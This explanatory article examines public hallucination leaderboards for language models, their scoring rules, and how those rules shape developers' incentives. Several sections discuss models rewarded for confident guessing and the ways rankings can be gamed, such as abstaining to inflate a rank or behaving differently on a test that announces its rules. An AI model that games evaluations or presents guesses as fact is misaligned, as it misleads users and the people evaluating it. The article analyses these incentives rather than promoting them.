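# What public hallucination rankings do to AI developers' incentives and to model behavior

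## What do public hallucination rankings measure, and who publishes them?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they present false or unsupported statements as fact. Since 2023, a handful of companies and university groups have published rankings that compare models on hallucination. Publishers generally give every model the same questions or documents, grade the output, usually with a second AI model (a judge model), and post the scores on a public web page. An early predecessor was TruthfulQA, a 2021 test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

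Publishers use different tests for false claims and unsupported claims. A closed-book test checks whether the model can answer correctly from memory, with no documents and no search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, an American television series. The correct answer is Tommy Morgan. A grounded test checks whether a document given to the model supports its output. In an example from the same suite, the model receives a text on how American courts have read a budget provision about medical marijuana. It is told to use only that text to answer a question about what the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded.

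A statement can pass one kind of test and fail the other. If the model adds a true fact about the First Circuit from memory, the grounded test still counts it as unsupported. If the document contains an error, an answer that repeats the error passes the grounded test.

### Counting the answers

A model's response to a short factual question can be graded as correct, partly correct, wrong or an abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these grades with a question about the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but too coarse, and "28.0" is wrong. A model abstains if it replies that it cannot be certain without checking a reliable table. Abstaining means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as distinct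 from refusing a request as harmful. Some publishers don't use the partly correct grade.

In the table below, c, p and w are the numbers of correct, partly correct and wrong answers, a is the number of abstentions, and N is the total of all four. The right-hand column applies five common measures to a hypothetical model that got 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstained on 30.

| Measure | Formula | Invented model |
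|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 50 / 100 = 50% |
| Attempted accuracy | c / (c + p + w) | 50 / 70 = 71% |
| Wrong-answer share | w / N | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it | w / (p + w + a) | 20 / 50 = 40% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w) / N | 100 × 30 / 100 = 30 |

The hallucination rate is the easiest of the five to misread because its denominator leaves out every question the model got right. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. When Jackson and colleagues launched their test, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The model therefore gave a wrong answer on 81% of the 61% of questions it did not get right, or about 49% of the whole test. The rate does not mean that four in five of its answers were false.

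The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or no answers at all. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, called this score the Omniscience Index until version 1.1. For some of its tests, Google prefers a sixth measure, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. The invented model's F1 score is about 59.

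### How the publishers build their tests

The oldest of the six rankings here is a grounded one from Vectara, a company that sells software for building AI assistants on top of a client's own documents. Vectara gives each model an article and instructs it to write a summary at most a fifth as long, using only what the article contains. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores the summary between 0 and 1, and the company counts anything under 0.5 as a hallucination. The ranking's "hallucination rate" is therefore the share of summaries that score under 0.5, and each of those summaries counts once, however many errors it contains.

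A model may also reply with a fixed sentence saying it can't summarize the text. Vectara leaves those articles out of the hallucination rate and lists an answer rate beside it to show how much each model skipped. The current collection has 3,792 simpler articles and 3,939 harder ones, the longest running to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The harder ones include, for example, a chip manual's account of which pins set the boot order. Vectara's researchers also run a second board, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. On that board, a general-purpose judge model does the grading instead, using examples of hallucinations that people have marked.

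OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, is the most straightforward closed-book test of the group. According to LLM Stats' *SimpleQA* page, it has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should be indisputable. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* also presents the test as a way to study calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers ask the model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage, then check how often answers given at that confidence level are correct.

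Google later cut the set to 1,000 questions because the original leaned toward certain topics and contained many near-duplicates (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025). Google's headline figure for the shorter set is the F1 score. Epoch AI, a research group, runs the same questions separately, reports plain accuracy, and adds an instruction that the exercise is a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer (Epoch AI, *SimpleQA Verified* page). A model can therefore have two quite different "SimpleQA Verified" scores that are both correct.

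Google DeepMind's FACTS is a suite of four tests, and its headline figure, the FACTS Score, is the average of the four accuracies.

The closed-book part, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions. Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflect the interests of many users and kept those on the least frequent topics. They then removed any question that any of five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answered correctly. Three human annotators checked each remaining answer. The answer also had to appear in Wikipedia, because Cheng and colleagues reasoned that every developer trains on Wikipedia, so every model has probably been trained on the fact.

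FACTS Search gives the model a search engine and 1,884 questions that require combining several facts, such as which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. FACTS Multimodal pairs about 1,500 images with questions. People wrote a list of facts for each image, and an answer must include the essential facts on the list and contradict nothing on it.

In FACTS Grounding, the model writes a long answer from a document, and one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. An answer can also fail for saying too little. If a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter and the model replies only that the company faced challenges, the judges mark the reply inaccurate because it is useless to the user, even though it is fully grounded in the document.

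FACTS Grounding uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 as judges. On 320 responses that people had also rated, Gemini agreed with the human verdict 76% of the time and GPT-5 agreed 72% of the time. People had accepted about 79% of those responses, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed more often. Cheng and colleagues chose the two models because they scored higher than the alternatives on macro-F1, which weights detecting bad responses and approving good ones equally. Still, a gap of a point or two between models on FACTS Grounding means little.

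*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes from academics and resembles ordinary use more than the other rankings do. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second AI model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, making each test a three-round conversation, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. Outside coding, the grading system draws five claims from each response, looks up the cited source on the web, and reads the full text where it can. It checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

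Their example is a claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The citation is real and its details are correct, but the claim fails because the cited paper requires answers that do not change over time. The hallucination rate on this board is mostly a share of claims, although for code the system judges the whole response at once. Vectara's rate is a share of summaries, and AA-Omniscience's is a share of the questions that a model did not get right, so a 10% rate on one board is not directly comparable to a 10% rate on another.

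### One AA-Omniscience question, from source to score

AA-Omniscience is the closed-book test that gives abstention the most explicit role. Its questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. An AI agent drafts them from authoritative, recent sources such as official documentation. Each question is meant to have one short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know.

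Many drafts fall short, and the agent revises or drops them. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the agent narrowed the question to the 2020 Privy Council case. It dropped a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a given price because it was too ambiguous to fix. It also dropped one about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, since that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. Artificial Analysis then tries the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set is hard enough, and people review the result.

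The model gets the question without tools or documents, along with an instruction to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. This is close to the opposite of what Epoch AI tells models on SimpleQA Verified, so the same model will probably behave differently under the two instructions. A judge model compares the reply with the reference answer and assigns one of the four grades. For the first version, the company chose a Gemini 2.5 Flash model as the judge because it had matched human graders better than the three other models the company tried.

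OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and the set has shrunk from 6,000 questions to 3,000. Each model answers every question once. The grades determine the net score, the accuracy and the hallucination rate. Accuracy makes up 10% of the company's Intelligence Index, a composite measure of general ability, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

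### Who leads

The table gives the leader of each ranking with the date of the standing.

| Ranking and publisher | Task | Questions | Grader | Headline metric | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination Leaderboard, Vectara | Summarize an article | 7,731, private | HHEM, Vectara's own detector | Share of summaries with a hallucination | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 3.3% (late 2025) |
| SimpleQA, OpenAI | Short closed-book questions | 4,326, public | Judge model | Accuracy | A 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (LLM Stats, undated) |
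| SimpleQA Verified, Google | Short closed-book questions | 1,000, public | Judge model | F1 score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.6 (September 2025) |
| FACTS, Google DeepMind | Closed-book, search, image and grounded tests | 3,513 public, the rest private | Mainly Gemini models; GPT-5 as second judge on Grounding | Average accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro, 68.8 (December 2025) |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis | Short closed-book questions, abstention encouraged | 3,000, part public | GPT-5.6 Luna | Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 54 (about November 1, 2026) |
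| HalluHard, academics | Three-round conversation with citations | 950 openers; a model writes the follow-ups | Judge model with web search | Share of checked claims that fail | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, 30.2% (February 2026) |

Developers have since replaced most of these leading models. The exception is AA-Omniscience, where the leader depends on the metric. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but is not in the top three by net score.

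Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 and answers 68% of questions correctly, so the net score formula implies that it answers about 22% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answers about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Carbon may know less, and it answers fewer questions, but it ranks first because it makes less than a quarter as many errors.

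### What the publishers sell

OpenAI and Google sell the models that their own tests rank. This is more awkward for Google, because FACTS is a live leaderboard and Gemini models held the top two places when it opened. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge on FACTS Parametric, where Gemini 3 Pro came first by 13 points. Cheng and colleagues checked for bias by grading with a mixed panel of Gemini, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and the ranking did not change. Some of Google's choices work against its own products. For example, FACTS Search excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, holds the private questions and runs the tests (Google DeepMind, 2025).

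Vectara sells HHEM, the grader its leaderboard uses, and a companion tool that corrects hallucinations. It ends the post introducing the current leaderboard by recommending both to readers who have a problem with hallucinations. The company has no obvious stake in whether Google or OpenAI comes out ahead, but it does have a stake in hallucination remaining a visible problem, and the newer, harder set of articles produced much higher rates than the old one. Vectara says it made the change because the leading models had bunched together at the top of the old leaderboard, which is a good reason regardless of the commercial effect.

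Artificial Analysis sells benchmarking, through subscriptions to its data and reports and through private testing for AI companies. It builds no competing model, but it works closely with the firms it ranks. Artificial Analysis (2026) disclosed at the time that Anthropic had given it access to Claude Fable 5 before the public release so that it could have scores ready. The HalluHard team works at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and at two research institutes in Tübingen, the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. It is the only one of the five publishers that doesn't sell anything to the readers of its ranking.

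## What behavior does each scoring rule reward?

When a model is unsure of an answer, it can guess or abstain, and the scoring rule determines which choice has the better expected score. Guessing is better when the model's probability of being right is above a confidence threshold, which is zero under plain accuracy and 50% under the net score. Under the hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it, guessing never has the better expected score, however likely the model is to be right. These thresholds describe the best strategy for a model whose developer cares only about the score. They are not evidence that any developer has trained a model that way.

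### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The best-known account is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. It starts with why models are unsure. Before a company trains a model to act as an assistant, it trains the model to predict a large body of text. Spelling patterns appear constantly in that text, but a person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, and the model can't infer it from anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the model's error rate after this first stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

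Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" to such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random can expect 25 points, while one that always answers "I don't know" gets none.

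Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*. On SimpleQA, o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model. It had apparently scored lower before because it withheld answers, not because it knew less.

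Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These nine include SWE-bench, which asks models to fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model rates replies from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score below a fair reply that contains a hallucination. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, looked at four other well-known ones and found that they give no credit for abstaining either.

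Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding hallucination tests is not enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They argue that a developer can use one dedicated test to stop a model from opening replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word has almost no effect on its other scores, whereas abstaining lowers its scores on nearly all the other tests.

As a rough example, suppose a developer averages scores from ten tests, nine scored by accuracy and one by net score, and the model uses the same confidence threshold for answering on all of them. Answering one more question on each test, with probability p of being right, adds an average of p points on each accuracy test and 2p − 1 on the net-score test. The total, 11p − 1, is positive when p is above 1/11, so the best threshold is about 9%, compared with 50% for the net-score test alone.

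The argument's weak point is its assumption that the model guesses equally on every test. A model could learn to abstain on AA-Omniscience, whose instructions encourage abstaining, and guess everywhere else. Both kinds of score would then look good, but users who give no such instruction might still get guesses.

### How other rules move the threshold

A ranking can raise the threshold by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − k(1 − p), so answering beats abstaining when p is greater than k/(k + 1). With no penalty, as in plain accuracy, the threshold is 0. The net score has a penalty of 1, so its threshold is 0.5. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that answer questions from a collection of documents, uses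 a penalty of 4, which gives a threshold of 0.8. Ravikumar traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition errors.

No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity of an elevator. A later section discusses how a buyer might choose a penalty.

Some measures have no fixed threshold, because the effect of one more answer depends on the model's other answers. The last column below uses the hypothetical model from the previous section, with 50 correct answers, 20 wrong answers and 30 abstentions.

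| Scoring rule | Where it appears | Answering helps when confidence is above | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | SimpleQA, FACTS | 0 | 0% |
| F1 score | SimpleQA Verified | Half the current F1 score | 29% |
| Net score | AA-Omniscience | 50% | 50% |
| Attempted accuracy | One of the two parts of F1 | The current attempted accuracy | 71% |
| Penalty of 4 | *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | 80% | 80% |
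| Hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience | No level is enough | Never |

F1 equals twice the number of correct answers, divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. It therefore raises the score on average when p is more than half the current F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot exceed 50%. It was about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led SimpleQA Verified with an F1 of 55.6%. Google's measure therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards many answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

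Vectara's ranking works much like attempted accuracy, because it leaves skipped articles out of the hallucination rate. A model with a 3.3% rate can lower that rate by skipping any article where its risk of hallucinating is above 3.3%. Readers would notice the skipping only if they looked at the separate answer rate.

Vectara's rule also rewards brevity, because a single unsupported claim makes the whole summary count as a hallucination. Suppose each claim has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported. A summary with 20 claims then has about an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a summary with 10 claims has about a 10% chance. FACTS Grounding applies the same all-or-nothing rule to long answers, but its judges also fail answers that say too little to be useful.

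### Telling the model the rule

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target in the question itself. For example, the question might include an instruction to answer only if more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a target t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t). The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version. Some exams for people have used penalties this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

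When a benchmark states its penalty for wrong answers, one model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, a cautious model does better if the penalty turns out to be high, and a bolder one does better if it is low. Kalai and colleagues want to add stated penalties to mainstream benchmarks like SWE-bench, not only to specialist hallucination tests.

AA-Omniscience instructs models to answer only when confident, but doesn't state the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will abstain on many questions where answering would raise its expected net score.

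Kalai and colleagues tested stated targets on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce hallucinations, they had each model answer twice, compare its answers, and abstain if they disagreed. On questions with no stated rule, this method cut errors in all four models but also cut accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it.

They then stated the scoring rule in each question, with targets of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and the method beat the unaided model every time. The result at 0% is weaker evidence, because the researchers changed the method there so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. At the higher targets, the result follows roughly from the arithmetic, since the new scores penalize the errors that the method removes. The experiment shows that a change of scoring can make a useful method look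 good, but not that developers would adopt the method as a result.

Models also followed the stated rule poorly, abstaining more as the target rose but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) helps explain why. It raised the penalty for errors and found that the models' average stated confidence barely changed. That confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, but the models did not use it to decide when to abstain. A simple rule of abstaining when confidence fell below the threshold would have scored better.

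*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that earlier training methods, which reward correct answers and penalize errors, give the model one fixed attitude to risk. It proposes training the model on confidence targets stated in the prompt, which may let the same model be bold for one user and cautious for another. Fixed penalties cause the same problem in rankings, because a board that always uses the net score rewards models for answering whenever they are more than 50% confident, regardless of how much risk the user accepts.

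There is still a case for leaving the penalty out of the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* withheld its scoring rule from the products to measure their behavior as sold. Ordinary users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A model could follow stated targets perfectly and still guess when none is stated, so a test with stated targets cannot replace a test of default behavior.

### Two objections to the incentive account

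Some researchers argue that hallucination is inevitable however people train or score models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers several proofs. One uses the halting problem, the task of working out whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No program can solve it in every case, so a model that answers every such question must be wrong infinitely often.

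OpenAI replies, in a post also called *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. OpenAI is right about this, because the halting proof covers only models that must output yes or no. It does not rule out a model that admits it can't tell. Mohsin and colleagues object that declining to answer reveals incompleteness, but a model can be incomplete without stating falsehoods. They also list right-or-wrong grading among the causes of hallucination, so their disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is narrower than it first appears.

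The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all improved abstention by training models for honesty, without waiting for the main benchmarks to change. Ravikumar, who supports benchmark reform, raises this objection and responds with the conjecture that such training helps mainly where a model already recognizes its own uncertainty.

Ravikumar cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, as evidence that a gap remains. In two pairs of models, training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. This shows that reasoning training can damage abstention, but not that benchmark scores led developers to choose it. Reforming the benchmarks could still help, but the evidence doesn't show that it is necessary.

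### A model that never answers

Penalizing wrong answers can reward models for not answering. On AA-Omniscience, abstaining scores 0, and most models had negative net scores at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model abstaining on every question would have placed fourth of the 36 they tested. They add that no real model came close to doing this. The lowest share of questions attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

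The same thing happens on SimpleQA. Ravikumar rescored published results for eight models from 2024, and a model that never answered would have outscored all of them. The table shows scores for four of the eight, first with one point deducted for each wrong answer and then with two.

| Model | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
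| o1-preview | 90.8% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 24.7% | 5.1% | 19.6% | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |

Claude 3 Haiku got very few answers right, but it beat GPT-4o under both penalties because it attempted only a quarter of the questions. With a penalty of 2, it also beat o1-preview, which got more than eight times as many questions right.

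These scores are correct in one sense. A model outscores one that never answers only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above the threshold. The best of the eight models on this measure, o1-preview, was right on 47% of its attempts, so someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would have been better off not asking it these questions.

But the publishers of SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience chose questions that strong models often get wrong. The same models could have scored well above zero on easier questions, so the silent model's rank depends partly on how hard the publisher made the test. This matters less at the top of AA-Omniscience now that the leading net score is 54. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores at a range of penalties, along with each model's abstention rate, so that readers can see when a high rank comes mostly from declining to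 answer.

### When a lower hallucination rate means more errors

Under AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, the silent model does even better. It makes no errors, so its rate is a perfect 0%.

The rate can also misleadingly rank one real model below another that gives fewer right answers and more wrong ones. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in January 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, which is higher than GPT-5's 81% at launch. But Gemini answered 54% of questions correctly and about 40% incorrectly, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and 49% incorrectly.

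This happens because the denominator leaves out correct answers. Suppose the hypothetical model, whose rate is 40%, learns the answers to ten questions on which it used to abstain. It still gives 20 wrong answers, but the number of questions it does not get right falls from 50 to 40. Its hallucination rate therefore rises to 50%, even though the model is more useful and makes no new errors.

The earlier table has no threshold for the hallucination rate because replacing an abstention with a wrong answer raises the rate, and replacing it with a correct one also raises it if the model has made at least one error elsewhere. The rate can still describe how a model behaves when it lacks an answer, but it is a poor target for developers and a poor basis for ranking models that know different amounts.

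### What the composite index rewards

Artificial Analysis includes both accuracy and the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, so the index also has a confidence threshold. The calculation below is our own, based on the published weights.

Let c be accuracy and h the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, so the non-hallucination rate is 1 − h. Let r be the weight of accuracy divided by the weight of non-hallucination. The weighted sum of the two components is proportional to r × c + (1 − h).

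Now suppose the model answers a small share e of the questions on which it used to abstain, with probability p of being right.

- Accuracy rises by e × p, which adds r × e × p to the total.
- The hallucination rate rises by e × (1 − p + hp)/(1 − c). The 1 − p comes from the new errors, and the hp comes from the smaller denominator that correct answers leave behind.

Answering pays when the gain is larger than the loss, which simplifies to:

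p > 1 / (r(1 − c) + 1 − h)

Artificial Analysis gave the two components equal weights of 6.25% in version 4.0 of the index, introduced in January 2026, so r was 1. For a model with an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 30%, the threshold was 0.83. Version 4.1, in June 2026, changed the weights to 8% and 4%, which raised r to 2 and lowered the same model's threshold to 0.59. The current weights of 10% and 5% keep that ratio. In its version notes, the company describes the June reweighting as a move toward agentic tasks, in which models carry out multi-step work, and does not mention guessing.

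The next table applies the formula to real models. The January figures are from VentureBeat. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 follow from the scores in the previous section, which are based on the newer question set.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Threshold, equal weights | Threshold, two-to-one weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical example | 50% | 30% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
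| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking (January 2026) | 43% | 58% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (January 2026) | 54% | 88% | 1.72 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 59% | 11% | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (November 2026) | 68% | 69% | 1.59 | 1.05 |

A threshold above 1 means that no answer is worth giving, however certain the model is. Under the equal weights of version 4.0, replacing one of Gemini 3 Pro's abstentions with a correct answer would have lowered its index score. A model that never answered would have received all 6.25 points for non-hallucination and none for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro received about 4.1 points across both. With the current weights and the same results, Gemini 3 Pro would get 6 points and the model that never answered would get 5.

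The new weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. Even at two to one, Fable 5.1's threshold is about 1 (the inputs are rounded, so it could be slightly lower). It answers so many questions correctly that few remain in the denominator of its hallucination rate, and it gets many of those wrong. Each correct answer in place of an abstention therefore raises the rate sharply. Correcting one of its errors would still improve both components of the index, while abstaining instead would improve only the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon makes far fewer errors, so the index rewards it for answering at 58% confidence.

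The scoring described above applies to 15% of the index. Other parts reward guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues describe. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, makes up another 10% and gives no credit for abstaining, so a model that abstained there as often as on AA-Omniscience would miss points it might have earned by guessing.

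## How do rankings enter developers' decisions?

A scoring rule can change a model's behavior only if the people training the model care about the score. Developers clearly use public scores to sell their models. It is much harder to tell whether a hallucination ranking has changed how any developer trains its models, because companies keep most of their training decisions private.

The most direct statement from a developer is in OpenAI's September 2025 post on hallucination, where Kalai and colleagues wrote that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. They made this claim about the industry in general and gave no example of a training decision, at OpenAI or elsewhere, that a scoreboard had influenced.

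### Launch pages and composite indexes

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model it released in September 2026, lists results for about 40 tests. It doesn't list AA-Omniscience separately, but it does include Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines AA-Omniscience with nine other tests. Astra scored 61.2 on the index, behind three Anthropic models, the best of which scored 65.7. OpenAI presumably includes this unflattering score because it expects customers to look for it.

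The index also gives developers an indirect reason to care about hallucination, even if they never quote the hallucination rate itself. Astra scored only 0.3 points higher on the index than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Non-hallucination had a 4% weight in version 4.1, so a model could gain 0.3 points by lowering its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience by 7.5 percentage points. It is unknown whether any developer has trained a model with this in mind.

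Other visible actions suggest that launch-day scores matter to developers. Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis early access to Claude Fable 5 so that its scores would be ready in time. OpenAI replaced a coding score of 57.7% with one of 57.9% after first publishing the Astra page, according to Forlini's Fortune report, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Customers would not notice such a small difference, but someone at OpenAI thought the change was worth making. Forlini adds that leading a benchmark can help a company win customers and sometimes recruit engineers and researchers.

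Meta denied in 2025 that it had artificially boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them. This is the clearest admission that a company manipulated its results, though it doesn't concern hallucination.

### GLM-5 and the metric it led

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5 in February 2026. The ranking company Artificial Analysis reported in *GLM-5* (2026) that the model had a net score of −1 on AA-Omniscience, 35 points above Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.7. Artificial Analysis said GLM-5 achieved this by abstaining more often and had the lowest level of hallucination among the models tested. VentureBeat then reported that GLM-5 "now leads the entire AI industry" in knowledge reliability, ahead of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

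A net score of −1 was far below the lead. Three models had already scored above zero when the ranking opened in November 2025. The table uses results from Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard as of early March. The wrong-answer shares and net scores follow from the other two columns, and each figure is rounded separately.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
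| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 91% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 46% | 33% | 61% | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 27% | 25% | 34% | 2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (reasoning) | 17% | 22% | 26% | −4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 29% | 64% | 90% | −35 |

GLM-5's score works out to 2 here, rather than −1, so Artificial Analysis may have rescored some answers after the launch. Either way, Gemini 3 Pro was well ahead.

The mistake probably came from confusing two metrics. Artificial Analysis uses "knowledge reliability" to describe what the net score measures, but its claim about GLM-5 was about the hallucination rate. VentureBeat quoted the net score alongside the lead reported for the hallucination rate, and the resulting claim was not true of either metric.

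Even the narrower claim is doubtful. When Jackson and colleagues launched the ranking, they gave Claude 4.5 Haiku a hallucination rate of 26% in one place and 28% in another, both well below GLM-5's 34%. Haiku still had a lower rate than GLM-5 in March, as did several other models, including Grok 3 mini. Artificial Analysis may have compared GLM-5 with a shorter list of current models.

GLM-5's behavior changed a lot, though. GLM-4.7 gave a right or wrong answer to about 93% of the questions, and GLM-5 to about 52%. The share of wrong answers fell by 39 points and the share of right answers by about 2, so almost all of the improvement came from withholding answers that would have been wrong.

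This change also raised GLM-5's general ranking. Its Intelligence Index score was 50, up from 42 for GLM-4.7, and it was the first model with downloadable weights to reach 50. Non-hallucination then made up 6.25% of the index, so the 56-point fall in the hallucination rate contributed 3.5 of the 8 points. Without that fall, GLM-5 would have scored about 46 or 47.

None of this shows that Z.ai trained GLM-5 to do well in the ranking. The results VentureBeat quotes from Z.ai's launch materials are for SWE-bench Verified, a software test, and Vending Bench 2, a simulated business. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* likewise attributes the AA-Omniscience result to Artificial Analysis, separately from the scores Z.ai reported.

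The timing fits an attempt to improve the ranking but does not prove one. Z.ai released the model three months after AA-Omniscience opened and a month after it became part of the index. Later versions kept the new behavior, with GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 each attempting 47% of the questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Z.ai therefore seems at least content with a model that abstains this often, whatever its original reason.

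The case shows how a rank can reach buyers without any effort from the developer. VentureBeat's article, written for business readers, ends by calling GLM-5 a "buy" for organizations that want to build an autonomous office. It is unknown whether any company shortlisted the model because of the hallucination claim.

### How Grok 4.20 came to have the lowest rate "on the market"

With Grok 4.20, the developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, made the claim itself. In March 2026, the ranking company Artificial Analysis reported that the model had a non-hallucination rate of 78% on AA-Omniscience (a hallucination rate of 22%), which it called a record. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported the record alongside a weaker result on the Intelligence Index, where Grok scored 48 with reasoning switched on, compared with 57 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4.

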